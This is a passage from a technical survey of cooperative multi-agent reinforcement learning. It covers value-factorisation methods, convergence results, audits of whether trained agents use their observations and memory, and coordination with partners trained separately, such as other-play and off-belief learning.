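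The comparison is only as relevant as the data. If B goes in a fraction q of the data, A's value for going exceeds its value for waiting by 1 − 3q, so the ranking reverses at the familiar threshold q = 1/3, even though the rules of the game stay the same.

In practice, the data usually comes from agents that mostly follow their current values. Under ε-greedy exploration, each agent takes its highest-valued action except with a small probability ε, when it picks at random. Suppose A currently prefers going, B prefers waiting and ε is 0.1, so each robot takes its preferred action 95% of the time. The additive fit then estimates 0.99 for "A goes, B waits", which is what the team usually does, and −1.71 for "A waits, B goes". The true reward is 1 in both cases.

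### What QPLEX and QFIX add

QPLEX and QFIX can represent many more team values than VDN and QMIX. Both use individual advantages, Aᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) − max Qᵢ(hᵢ, ·), which are zero for an agent's preferred action and negative for the rest. Leaving out some rescaling, QPLEX computes

Q_tot(**h**, **a**) = V(**h**) + Σᵢ λᵢ(**h**, **a**) · Aᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ), where every λᵢ > 0

If every agent takes its preferred action, the sum is zero and Q_tot equals V. Any other joint action scores lower. The weights λᵢ depend on the whole joint action, so the network can learn a different penalty for each joint action. Baisero and colleagues describe the resulting class as IGM-complete, meaning that it contains every team value that satisfies IGM, apart from a technical condition.

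Their own method, QFIX, reaches the same class with a single weight:

Q_tot(**h**, **a**) = w(**h**, **a**) · A_base(**h**, **a**) + b(**h**), where w > 0

A_base is the joint advantage computed by a simpler model, such as VDN or QMIX. On nine SMACv2 scenarios, variants of QFIX improved on the models they extended and performed at least marginally better than QPLEX overall, with more stable training. In one group of scenarios, the smallest QFIX mixing network had about 20,000 parameters, compared with 135,000 for QPLEX's.

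This flexibility makes the per-agent values less informative. If we double every Aᵢ and halve w, Q_tot stays the same. We could also reorder an agent's actions below the top one and choose new weights that restore Q_tot. In VDN and QMIX, an agent's full ranking of actions reflects the estimated team value, but in an IGM-complete model only the top action has to.

### Two best joint actions

The doorway game has two best joint actions, which makes IGM harder to satisfy. Under Baisero and colleagues' definition, combining the agents' individually best actions in every possible way must give exactly the set of best joint actions. The combinations would include both solutions only if going and waiting tied for A and also for B. But they would then also include "both go" and "both wait", which are not optimal.

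*Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proves the corresponding result for the XOR game, that no method satisfying this form of IGM can represent the payoffs exactly. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker form, in which every combination of individually best actions must be optimal but Q_tot may have other maxima as well. Under this form, going can be A's higher-valued action and waiting B's while Q_tot gives the reverse arrangement its correct value of 1. VDN and QMIX still can't represent the payoffs, because both robots take their lower-valued action in the reverse arrangement, and a monotonic function must give that combination the lowest value.

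For QFIX the obstacle is much smaller. Suppose A prefers going and B prefers waiting, each robot's other action has an advantage of −1, and b is 1. Weights of 2 for "both go" and 1 for "both wait" then give the correct values of −1 and 0. When A waits and B goes, a weight of 0.0005 gives 0.999, where the correct value is 1. The fit can be as close as we like, but never exact. A model with the two robots' preferences swapped would fit equally well, so we could tell from the values which convention this team has learned, but not that the other one is just as good.

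The experiments on the XOR game fit this analysis. With uniform data, VDN, QMIX and QPLEX all failed to reach zero error. With ε-greedy data, all three gave a value of about 1 to one of the optimal joint actions but could give arbitrary values to the other joint actions. The errors of VDN and QMIX grew during training, while QPLEX's kept shrinking without reaching zero.

### Divergence and convergence

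The target y includes the network's own estimate of the next state's value, so an error in one round of fitting can carry over into the next. Wang and colleagues prove that the additive form can make these errors grow without limit. Their example has two states and two agents with two actions each. In the first state, the team earns 1 if both agents choose action 1, and nothing otherwise. If both choose action 2, the team moves permanently to a second state with no rewards. The best policy is for both agents to always choose action 1, which gives a return of 1/(1 − γ).

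Let V be the current estimate for the first state, and take the second state's value as zero. The targets are 1 + γV when both agents choose action 1, γV when they choose differently, and 0 when both choose action 2. On uniform data, the additive fit gives "both choose action 1" a value of

3/4 + (5γ/4) · V

This is the highest fitted value, so it becomes the next V. If γ is above 4/5, each round multiplies V by more than 1. With γ = 0.99 and a starting estimate of 0, V passes the true value of 100 in round 17 and exceeds 130,000 by round 50. Both agents correctly prefer action 1 throughout, so the team behaves optimally even as its values become useless for predicting return.

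Data closer to the team's current behaviour helps. Wang and colleagues prove that if ε is small enough and the agents collect new data in every round, the additive method has at least one stable set of values that produces the optimal policy. This guarantee is local, so it may not help a team that starts far from those values. In the doorway game, suppose both robots prefer waiting and ε is 0.1. Each robot then earns more reward by going, because its partner nearly always waits, so an exact refit makes both prefer going. The next refit makes both prefer waiting again, and the cycle repeats. In practice, sampling noise and older data would probably break the symmetry.

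For IGM-complete factorisation, Wang and colleagues prove convergence to the optimal value function from any starting point. Since the class can match each round's targets exactly, each round of fitting is an ordinary Bellman update, which brings the estimates closer to the true values by a factor of at least γ. The proof makes several demanding assumptions:

- Every joint action appears in the data.
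- Each round finds the best possible fit.
- Each agent's current observation reveals the full state. Otherwise, the best action for A might depend on something only B has seen, which A's value function has no way to take into account.

Tied optima need care because the XOR game has no exact fit under the set form of IGM. Wang and colleagues also note that no algorithm can guarantee global convergence in infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs. In their StarCraft experiments, they added the full state to every agent's observation to match the theory. When learning from fixed datasets on nine maps, QPLEX performed well and VDN performed poorly.

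Tao and colleagues study what happens when training starts from a suboptimal joint action. The currently preferred joint action affects the next fit, for instance through the exploration data or the loss weights, and that fit determines the next preferred action. They call a joint action a stable point if this process can return the same action. QPLEX can have several suboptimal stable points. In weighted QMIX, which gives less weight to apparently inferior joint actions, the optimum is sometimes not a stable point, so training can move away from it. These findings are consistent with the convergence theorem, which assumes that each round finds the best fit.

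The practical effect appears in Tao and colleagues' predator–prey experiments, where eight agents had to capture prey in groups of at least two and the team received a penalty when an agent tried alone. All the methods did well without a penalty. As the penalty rose to 5, the existing methods learned to avoid capturing prey and got a return of about zero. Tao and colleagues' method, which refits the values in several rounds and ignores payoffs no better than the best found so far, still performed well. In a team trained with one of the existing methods, a low value for "capture" would therefore mostly reflect the penalty for trying with an uncoordinated partner.

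### Training without the monotonicity constraint

In *Beyond Monotonicity*, Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) removed QMIX's monotonicity constraint, so nothing in the network guarantees IGM. They point out that Q_tot can match every payoff perfectly while the per-agent values favour the wrong actions, because the mixing network can compensate for almost any set of inputs.

They argue that near-greedy exploration corrects this. Their analysis covers only games with one state and a unique best joint action, which excludes the doorway game. They model training as continuous gradient descent on the loss and conclude that perfect fits that violate IGM are unstable saddle points, while those that satisfy it are stable. The instability result can't hold as stated. The loss is a weighted sum of squares, so a perfect fit, with a loss of zero, is a minimum and can't be a saddle point. The support for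 the method therefore comes from the experiments.

In one of these, two agents each choose among three actions. They earn 12 if both choose action 1, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. The table lists the values that one agent learned under four methods. The third method, QTRAN, adds training penalties to encourage IGM.

| Method | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Team's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
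| QMIX | −5.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| QPLEX | 1.9 | −8.7 | −8.8 | 12 |
| QTRAN | 6.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 12 |
| QMIX without monotonicity | 8.1 | −4.3 | −4.3 | 12 |

The last three teams behave identically, but their values for the same action range from 1.9 to 8.1. QTRAN's values for actions 2 and 3 also differ, although both actions have identical payoffs. QPLEX found the best joint action even though it estimated about −44 for joint actions that earn 0.

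Hu and colleagues' full method also beat QMIX on several difficult StarCraft maps and football tasks. The method included a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, and its learning targets used the value of the action actually taken next instead of the highest-valued action. Removing the monotonicity constraint without these additions gave very poor results on one of the hard maps. The experiments therefore show that teams can do well without enforced monotonicity, but they don't show that ordinary near-greedy training is enough.

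### Comparison with policy gradients

The permutation game extends the XOR game to n agents. Each agent chooses a number from 1 to n, and the team earns 1 only if all the numbers differ. Four agents have 256 joint actions, and 24 are optimal. Policy gradient methods don't need a value for each joint action, so tied optima don't cause the same representation problem. In the four-agent experiments, agents with separate policies always settled on one of the 24 solutions. When each agent could see the choices of the agents before it, the policy learned all 24, but such a team has to communicate while acting.

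In a longer version of the XOR game, two agents have to cross a narrow bridge in opposite directions. Policy gradient methods with agent-specific policies reached the best possible score of −0.48 in all three runs. QMIX averaged −1.18 and QPLEX −1.48, and their scores varied widely between runs. The paper attributes these lower scores to the limits of factorised values. This explanation is less convincing for QPLEX, which can approximate tied payoffs closely, so training difficulties may matter more there.

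On the standard benchmarks, policy gradient methods did better than value-based ones on most of the StarCraft maps and football scenarios tested. The exceptions include one football scenario in which a system based on QPLEX won 86.8% of episodes and the best policy gradient method won 53.3%. The value-based systems in these tests were larger and had additional components, so the results don't isolate the effect of factorisation.

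*Why do policy gradient methods work so well in cooperative MARL?* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) summarises the permutation result as showing that factorised methods "could not represent optimal policies". But the proof is only about representing payoffs. An optimal policy for the doorway game only requires A to assign a higher value to going than to waiting, and B to do the reverse, which even VDN can represent.

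### What the values tell an inspector

When an agent isn't exploring, it takes the action with the highest per-agent value, so we can use these values to determine exactly what it will do in a given situation. We can also change the agent's observation and see whether its top action changes. Both results are facts about the policy and hold even if every value is a poor estimate of return.

Under VDN, when the conditions of Wang and colleagues' formula hold and the targets are accurate, the gap between an agent's values for two actions is the average difference in return when its partners act as they did in the data. In the ε-greedy doorway example, B's value for waiting exceeds its value for going by 1.85, and the true difference is 2 when A always goes. The two numbers are close because the data closely matches A's current behaviour. The gap would be a poor approximation with a partner that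 usually waits.

Per-agent values can't be meaningfully compared between agents. In VDN, adding 100 to all of A's values and subtracting 100 from all of B's changes neither Q_tot nor any action, so higher values for A don't mean that A contributes more. In QMIX, the mixing network can similarly offset a rescaling of any agent's values. Some factorised models, such as QCoFr and CMQ, are designed to be more readable, but a readable formula can still fit the task poorly.

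A low value is also weak evidence that an action is bad, since the agent may just have lacked a cooperative partner during training. To measure what an action is worth, testers can force the agent to take it, keep the other agents' policies fixed and compare average returns over many episodes. This avoids errors from fitting the values, but the result applies only to those partners.

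## Whether trained policies use their observations and memory

Seeing which action a trained agent takes doesn't show what the action depends on. In theory, an agent in a Dec-POMDP should use its observations and memory to infer what it can't see, including what its teammates will do. Some trained teams score well without doing this, by playing fixed sequences of actions or relying on agreements that need no observations. On many standard tasks, memory doesn't raise the score. It is harder to establish what a particular team does with its observations, because most of the evidence is statistical.

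### What an agent should keep track of

An agent that can't see the state can keep a belief, which is a probability for each possible state given everything the agent has observed and done. After taking action a and receiving observation o, it updates its belief b to b′ using Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) · b(s)

The sum gives the probability of each new state s′ before the latest observation is taken into account. Multiplying by O(o | s′), the probability of the observation in state s′, gives more weight to states that fit the observation. Rescaling then makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the tiger problem, suppose each hint is right 85% of the time. The agent's belief that the tiger is on the left starts at 50%, then rises to 85% after one hint pointing left, 97% after two and 99.5% after three. An agent acting alone needs only this belief from its history to act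 optimally.

A team needs more, because the result of an action also depends on what the teammates do next. *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* (2014) describes a multiagent belief, which assigns a probability to every combination of a state and the teammates' remaining plans. An agent can use this belief to calculate the value of any of its own plans, and if it knows its teammates' policies, it can update the belief from its own history. But *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) points out that the agents can't calculate a single joint belief while they act, because they lack the necessary information about each other.

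Deep reinforcement learning agents don't calculate beliefs explicitly, but there is good evidence that a recurrent network can learn to track them when there is only one agent. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained recurrent networks on maze and hiking tasks for which they could calculate or approximate the correct belief. They then estimated the mutual information between the hidden states and the beliefs:

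I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log [p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y))]

The mutual information between X and Y is the average amount of information that X gives about Y, and it is zero only if the two are independent. During training, the hidden states' mutual information with beliefs about the parts of the state that mattered for acting well increased, and their mutual information with beliefs about irrelevant parts decreased. Networks that reached higher mutual information also tended to earn higher returns. So ordinary training can produce something like belief tracking, at least when an agent has no partners to form a convention with.

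### Fixed action sequences in StarCraft

If every episode starts in the same state and the world always responds to a joint action in the same way, a team can act optimally by following a fixed sequence of actions. Such an open-loop policy needs only the time step and the agent's index. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested how far the original StarCraft tasks allow this. They trained MAPPO and QMIX agents whose policies received only these two inputs, and compared them with agents that also received the usual observations.

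With MAPPO, the open-loop agents matched the ordinary ones on several maps. On others they did clearly worse but still won often. At least one of the two algorithms produced a good open-loop policy on 10 of the benchmark's 14 maps.

In a second test, Ellis and colleagues hid every feature of the state and the observations and tried to predict a trained QMIX team's joint Q-value from the time step alone. The typical error was 5–10% of the average Q-value for most of an episode. This is weaker evidence than the win rates, because the Q-values of a good action and a bad one may differ by less than 10%. The time step could therefore be enough to predict roughly how well the team will do, but not enough to choose the right action.

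Both tests concern what is possible on the maps. An ordinary agent trained on the same maps might still use its observations, even though it could have won without them.

On SMACv2, which randomizes unit types and starting positions, the open-loop agents didn't learn a good policy on any map. But randomness alone doesn't make agents depend on each other's information. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability "meaningful" when one agent sees something that matters for another agent's choice and that the other agent doesn't know and can't infer from its own observation. They argue that SMAC has little of this, because the units see far enough to have most of the relevant information in common. They therefore added a separate challenge to SMACv2 in which only the first unit to spot an enemy can see it. QMIX and MAPPO both struggled under this rule, although they came close to solving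 some of the same maps without it.

### The Prediction Game

*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2025) introduces the Prediction Game, a task that seems to require agents to model each other. At every step, each agent chooses one of four actions and predicts what every other agent will choose. Each agent observes only the previous actions of its two immediate neighbours. The shared reward is the accuracy of the predictions.

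Agents can solve the game without observing anything. If every agent always plays action 2 and predicts that the others will do the same, every prediction is correct.

Tessera and colleagues trained teams of four agents with IPPO, using either recurrent networks or feed-forward networks, which have no memory. They also trained "blind" versions that received no observations, not even of their own past actions. They then replaced two of the four agents with agents that follow fixed policies and tested the teams again without further training.

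| Agents | Score with training partners | Score with two fixed-policy partners |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Feed-forward | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Recurrent, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Feed-forward, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind agents scored nearly as well as the sighted agents when paired with their training partners. All four scores fell by about half with the new partners, and the sighted agents no longer had a clear advantage. They should have kept some of that advantage if they had been using their observations to predict their neighbours. The size of the fall is less informative, because even an ideal agent can't know at the start of an episode what an unfamiliar partner will do.

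The mutual information between the sighted agents' observations and actions was also low, but this would be expected even from an attentive agent. If every partner always plays the same action, the observations never vary, so their mutual information with anything else is zero. The replacement test is better evidence because the new partners produce new observations. However, it can't distinguish an agent that has learned to ignore its neighbours from one that never had a chance to learn how to respond to them.

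Next, Tessera and colleagues trained new agents alongside two partners that never learn. Each partner repeats one action for k steps, then moves to the next, and starts every episode at a random point in its cycle. With k = 3, it might play 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3. A blind agent cannot tell where the partner is in its cycle. A neighbour without memory that sees the partner play 1 should predict another 1, which will be right two-thirds of the time. A neighbour with memory can count the repetitions and also predict the switch.

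The recurrent agents did best and learned effective policies, the feed-forward agents did worse, and the blind agents did worst, failing to model their partners. Actions also shared much more information with observations and hidden states than in the first experiment. The agents in that experiment had the same kinds of network, so they had the capacity to learn a grounded policy, but their task didn't require it.

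Blind agents also earned what Tessera and colleagues call non-trivial returns with several of the simulated robots in MABrax, a standard benchmark. Unlike the open-loop StarCraft agents, they didn't receive the time step.

### An audit of 37 scenarios

In a 2026 follow-up, Tessera and colleagues examined trained teams in 37 scenarios from the five families of environments introduced earlier. They trained recurrent and feed-forward agents with IPPO and MAPPO, using ten random seeds for each combination. For the original Overcooked, they used only IPPO, because a central critic adds nothing when every agent sees the full state.

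One of their measures uses only scores. The memory–reactive gap is the difference in average return between matched recurrent and feed-forward runs:

Δ = J(recurrent) − J(feed-forward)

A one-sided statistical test then checks whether the median gap is above zero, at the 5% level.

The other measures use conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z). This is the information that X provides about Y to someone who already knows Z. Below, Aᵢ is agent i's current action, Oᵢ is its current observation, and Hᵢ is its history up to the previous step:

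- **History–action relevance**, I(Hᵢ; Aᵢ | Oᵢ), is how much an agent's history tells us about its action beyond what its current observation does.
- **Private information flow** from i to j, I(Hᵢ, Oᵢ; Aⱼ | Hⱼ, Oⱼ), is how much i's history and observation tell us about j's action, if we already know j's own.
- **Action–action coupling**, I(Aᵢ; Aⱼ | Oᵢ, Oⱼ), is how closely two simultaneous actions are related beyond what the current observations explain. Tessera and colleagues treat it as a sign of synchronous coordination, such as fixed roles.
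- **Directed action information** from i to j is the average over the episode's steps of I(Hᵢ; Aⱼ | Hⱼ), or how much i's past tells us about j's next action beyond j's own past. They treat it as a sign of coordination over time.

Tessera and colleagues divide each of these by the remaining uncertainty about the action to get a number between 0 and 1. They represent an agent's history by the network's hidden state if the agent is recurrent, and by a window of recent steps if it is feed-forward. To allow for estimation error, they shuffle each agent's actions within each episode and recalculate the measure. They count a property as present if the original value is higher than the average shuffled value.

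In the speaker–listener task from MPE, the speaker sees which landmark is the goal, and the listener has to travel there using only the speaker's messages. Directed action information was higher in this task than in the other two MPE tasks, as we would expect if the speaker's past messages guide the listener's movements.

The table shows in how many scenarios each property was present:

| Environment | Scenarios | Memory raises the score | Private information flow | Synchronous coupling | Temporal influence |
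|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, V2 maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MABrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked, original | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| OvercookedV2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| **Total** | **37** | **16** | **26** | **24** | **30** |

History–action relevance exceeded its baseline in all 37 scenarios. Tessera and colleagues conclude that trained policies always depend somewhat on history, but much of this dependence may be redundant, since memory raised the score in only 16 scenarios.

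Memory helps in all 15 MPE and SMAX scenarios but in only one of the other 22. The overall figure of 43% therefore depends heavily on which scenarios were included, and 16 of the 37 are Overcooked layouts.

### What the score comparison establishes

The memory–reactive gap is the most reliable of these measures because it doesn't require estimating information from limited data. But a recurrent network can benefit from memory without tracking beliefs, by using its hidden state as a clock. On maps where an open-loop policy works, a clock would let the agent follow a memorised sequence of actions instead of reasoning about hidden information. This may explain part of the gain on the original SMAX maps, which imitate the StarCraft tasks that Ellis and colleagues tested. It is less likely to explain the gain on the V2 maps, where units and positions vary.

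Likewise, the absence of a gain doesn't show that a task has no use for memory. A recurrent policy can do everything a reactive policy can by ignoring its hidden state, so if it scores lower, the cause must be in the training. The recurrent agents had the lower median score in nine of the 11 OvercookedV2 layouts, and in one layout of the original game they scored 220 points less. The comparison therefore measures how much these algorithms gained from memory within a given training budget, and the task may allow a larger gain.

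Agents can also store information outside their networks. In OvercookedV2, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) saw agents place an ingredient on a counter as a signal to their partner. The ingredient stays there, so a partner without memory can respond to it several steps later. A policy without memory may therefore succeed on a task that requires the team to retain information.

### What the information measures establish

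The information measures have a more basic problem. When the agents act, each one's choice depends only on its own history and current observation, apart from independent chance. For some of the measures, we can therefore work out the true value in advance:

- History–action relevance must be zero for a feed-forward agent, which chooses from its current observation alone.
- Action–action coupling must be zero for a pair of feed-forward agents, for the same reason.
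- Private information flow must be zero for every agent, with or without memory. Once we know everything that j's choice is based on, i's information can't improve our prediction. This is true even in the speaker–listener task, because the goal affects the listener only through messages that the listener has already received.

The audit's estimates are often well above these true values. It estimated history–action relevance at 0.46 for the feed-forward IPPO agents that control a simulated ant and at 0.02 for the recurrent ones. In the smallest kitchen of the original Overcooked, the estimates were 0.16 for feed-forward agents and 0.08 for recurrent agents.

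Tessera and colleagues acknowledge that their estimators are biased and rely on the shuffled baseline to correct for this. But shuffling an agent's actions breaks the link between each action and the observation that prompted it. An agent's history is usually closely related to its current observation, so an estimator that accounts for the observation imperfectly will attribute some of the observation's influence to the history. The shuffled data contain no such influence to misattribute. A value above the baseline may therefore mean only that the agent responds to its current observation.

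As a result, the finding of history dependence in all 37 scenarios is weakly supported, and the 26 cases labelled private information flow don't demonstrate it. The evidence for synchronous coupling is also weak, since most values are between 0.00 and 0.02. All five original Overcooked layouts count as coupled, but the estimates there are about as high for feed-forward agents, whose true value is zero, as for recurrent ones.

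The threshold is also lenient. Tessera and colleagues take the highest value for any agent under any training set-up and require only that it exceed the baseline average. If there were no real dependence, an unbiased estimate would exceed that average about half the time. With four independent set-ups, at least one would exceed it about 94% of the time. They call the rule conservative, which is fair for conclusions that a property is absent, but the rule makes it easy to conclude that a property is present.

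Directed action information is a sounder measure because it leaves out j's current observation. The latest message to the listener isn't part of the listener's past, so the speaker's past can help predict what the listener does next. But one agent's past can help predict another's action without influencing it. Suppose two StarCraft units each retreat when they see a certain enemy, and one sees it a step earlier. The first unit's past will help predict the second unit's retreat, even if the second would have retreated anyway. Tessera and colleagues describe a positive result as indicating "genuine causal influence from past actions", but they later caution, correctly, that all their measures capture statistical dependence and not causation.

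Researchers studying communication between agents encountered this problem earlier. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) found that messages can carry information about the sender even when the receiver does not use them, and recommended changing the messages to see whether the receiver's behaviour changes. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) also favours measures of causal influence.

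### Two checks: Overcooked and noisy observations

Tessera and colleagues see the two versions of Overcooked as validating the measure of private information flow. In the original, both cooks see the whole kitchen, so neither has private information. In the new version, Gessler and colleagues limited each cook's view and added recipes visible only near an indicator. The share of layouts with private information flow rose from one in five to nine in eleven.

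The measure seems to respond to the redesign. With recurrent MAPPO agents, its values were 0.09–0.12 in the six layouts created for the new version, compared with 0.01–0.08 across the original game. But this doesn't show that the cooks use each other's information. Adding one cook's observations to the other's gives the estimator little new information when both see the same kitchen, but more when they see different parts of it. The extra information could improve an imperfect prediction even if the cooks ignored each other. The counts are also not quite comparable, because the property could appear in four training set-ups in the new version and only two in the original.

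In SMAX, private information flow appeared in two-thirds of the original maps and two-thirds of the V2 maps. Tessera and colleagues suggest that the redesign may not have increased meaningful partial observability as intended. However, Ellis and colleagues addressed partial observability mainly through a separate challenge that restricts which agents can see an enemy. They randomised units and positions to stop agents from winning with fixed sequences of actions.

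For the second check, Tessera and colleagues added random noise, with up to a quarter of the variance of the signal, to the observations of feed-forward IPPO agents in two MPE tasks. In simple spread, the agents have to cover separate landmarks. In simple reference, each agent knows the other's goal and has to communicate it. The mutual information between observations and actions was higher in simple spread, and noise also reduced the score more there.

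This result is consistent with the measure, but two tasks are too few to establish a general relationship. Covering landmarks may require more precise positioning, in which case noise would reduce performance more even if both teams relied equally on their observations.

Testers can make more specific interventions because they can run a trained policy on any input they choose. They could replace one agent's observation with one from another episode, or reset its hidden state halfway through an episode, and see whether its action changes. Repeating this in many situations would show whether the policy depends on the observation or hidden state. Letting the episode continue would then show whether that dependence affects the reward.

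### Whether the benchmarks or the training are at fault

Tessera and colleagues mainly blame the benchmarks. In the Prediction Game, the same kinds of network learned grounded policies once their partners became unpredictable, so they argue that researchers should build tasks that can't be solved by convention. The game supports them on one important point. A team that always plays action 2 predicts perfectly and couldn't earn more reward by reasoning about partners, so the algorithm that learned this convention did solve the task it was given.

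The alternative is that training favours shortcuts. When a convention and a grounded policy earn similar rewards, something in the training process other than the reward must determine which one the agents learn. In the Prediction Game, this would plausibly favour conventions. If one agent happens to play action 2 slightly more often, its partners gain by predicting 2 more often. That agent then gains by playing 2 even more, since this makes their predictions more accurate. The agents can reach full agreement this way without learning anything about their observations.

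The experiment with unpredictable partners changed the task and the training data at the same time, so it can't settle the question. It does show that the networks are capable of grounded behaviour, but not how often training would produce such behaviour on a task that also allowed a slightly worse shortcut.

In 2025, Tessera and colleagues found that feed-forward agents did about as well as recurrent ones in Hanabi, and concluded that the game doesn't adequately test memory-based reasoning. The 2026 audit again found no significant gain from recurrence, but this time they wrote that IPPO and MAPPO fail to make meaningful use of recurrent networks in this game. These explanations differ on whether the benchmark or the training is responsible. The training explanation would be right if another method produced agents that used memory and scored clearly higher.

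The audit examined only two closely related policy gradient algorithms, both without parameter sharing, and no value-based methods such as QMIX. Tessera and colleagues note that other algorithms might give different results on the same scenarios.

The two explanations also call for different remedies. If the benchmarks are the problem, researchers can design better ones. But someone who trains a team for a real job can't redesign the job to rule out shortcuts. If the job can be done by convention, the team may learn a grounded policy only if its designers vary the partners and conditions during training, even when this doesn't improve its ordinary score.

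## Why teams trained separately fail to work together

Agents that train together learn to rely on each other's habits. A second training run of the same method may produce different habits, so agents from the two runs can fail when paired, even if each team scores well on its own. Tests with unfamiliar partners reveal this problem. In the Prediction Game, such partners roughly halved the score.

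### Self-play and cross-play scores

A self-play score is the reward of agents tested with the partners they trained with, and a cross-play score is the reward of agents taken from separate training runs. For two teams π and ρ of two agents each, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score as the average over the two ways of mixing them:

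XP(π, ρ) = ½ · [J(π_A, ρ_B) + J(ρ_A, π_B)]

Here J is the expected return. To evaluate a training method, researchers usually run it several times with different random seeds and average the cross-play score over pairs of runs. A large gap between self-play and cross-play scores suggests that the agents depend on their training partners.

Suppose that in the doorway game, team 1 has learned that A goes and team 2 has learned that B goes. The rewards are:

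| | B from team 1 (waits) | B from team 2 (goes) |
|---|---|---|
| **A from team 1 (goes)** | 1 | −1 |
| **A from team 2 (waits)** | 0 | 1 |

Both teams have a self-play score of 1. The mixed pairs earn −1 and 0, so the cross-play score is −0.5. If each convention emerges in half of all training runs, two random runs will agree half the time, and the expected cross-play score is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−0.5) = 0.25. The robots would do slightly better with strangers if each went with probability 1/3, for an expected score of 1/3.

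Grounded policies can clash in the same way. Suppose the robots have the camera that shows which of them is nearer to the door, and each is nearer half the time. One team may learn that the nearer robot goes, and another that the farther robot goes. Both teams score 1, but a pair with one robot from each team collides half the time and waits half the time, so it again averages −0.5.

### The lever game and other-play

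Many conventions are interchangeable because of a symmetry, which is a relabelling of the states, actions and observations that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. Relabelling a good joint policy in this way gives another that earns the same expected reward, so the reward does not determine which one training produces.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. They get a reward of 1 if they choose the same lever and nothing otherwise. If the levers are identical, the strangers can only guess, so their expected reward is 0.1. If the reward for matching on one lever is 0.9 instead of 1, a team that trains together will choose one of the other nine, since their reward is higher. But players from two such teams would choose the same one only a ninth of the time, so strangers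 should choose the 0.9 lever.

The other-play objective leads to this choice. Ordinary training maximises J(π_A, π_B), whereas other-play maximises

E_φ [J(π_A, φ(π_B))]

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random. Each agent therefore learns to cooperate with a randomly relabelled version of its partner. In the lever game, a relabelling can shuffle the nine equal levers but must leave the 0.9 lever where it is. If both agents choose the 0.9 lever with probability x, the objective is

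0.9x² + (1 − x)²/9

This equals 1/9 at x = 0 and reaches its maximum of 0.9 at x = 1. The distinctive lever would remain the best choice as long as its payoff were above 1/9.

Other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries, and separately trained agents can still learn different conventions if those conventions aren't relabellings of each other. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel et al., 2025) discusses a two-round game with only two levers. After choosing the same lever in the first round, the agents can both repeat their choice or both switch. Either rule works if both agents follow it, but an agent that repeats will fail with one that switches, and relabelling the levers doesn't turn one rule into the other. To choose between such rules, *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) adds a tie-breaking rule to other-play.

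In the doorway game, the relevant symmetry swaps the two robots. If we extend other-play to cover this swap, the best value it can achieve is 1/3, the same as for robots that share a policy. Because the game has no option like the 0.9 lever, other-play can reduce the loss from guessing but not eliminate it.

### Off-belief learning

In *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021), the remedy is to control what agents infer from each other's past actions. Training starts from a fixed policy π₀, which usually acts at random, and produces a new policy π₁. When choosing an action, an agent assumes that everyone followed π₀ until now and will follow π₁ from now on. The value of action a after history h is

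Q(a | h) = E[r + V(next history)]

The average is over the situations the agent might be in if π₀ had produced the past, and V is the expected return when everyone follows π₁ afterwards. The probability of each action under π₁ is proportional to exp(Q/T), where the temperature T controls how random the policy is.

If a partner acts at random, its choice of action reveals nothing about what it knows. An agent can still use the information the action directly provides, such as the colour of a card, but not what the partner may have meant by it. Using only this direct information is a stricter kind of grounding than responding to observations.

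In ordinary training, the best time to give a hint and the best way to interpret it depend on each other, and several conventions can make each the best choice given the other. Off-belief learning removes this circularity by using π₀ to fix the interpretation in advance. Hu and colleagues prove that the solution is unique by working backwards from the end of a finite game. The beliefs and rewards determine the values at the last decision, and the formula turns these values into action probabilities. The values at each earlier decision depend only on the beliefs and the later probabilities, so they are uniquely determined too.

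The proof requires that the agents take turns. If they act simultaneously, the designer can put their choices in an order and hide each choice from the agents that follow. In the doorway game, suppose A chooses first and T is close to zero. B assumes that A chose at random, so B does better by waiting and waits. A expects B to wait, so A goes. Every training run with this order would reach this solution, but the reverse order would produce the opposite convention, so separate designers would have to agree on the order.

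Banning conventions can lower a team's reward. In one of the paper's games, Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob earns the team 10 points for guessing correctly and loses 10 for guessing wrong. Alice can turn on a light without losing points, or show Bob the pet and lose the team 5. Teams trained by self-play use the light as a code and earn 10, but partners from teams with opposite codes get −10. At the first level of off-belief learning, Bob learns nothing from the light, so Alice shows him the pet, and she and any partner trained the same way earn 5.

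Repeating the procedure brings some conventions back. Level 2 uses the level 1 policy as its π₀, so an agent can infer that its partner gave a hint because the information was useful. Each level has a unique solution in theory, but training noise can add up over the levels and cause separate runs to learn different policies.

### Results in Hanabi

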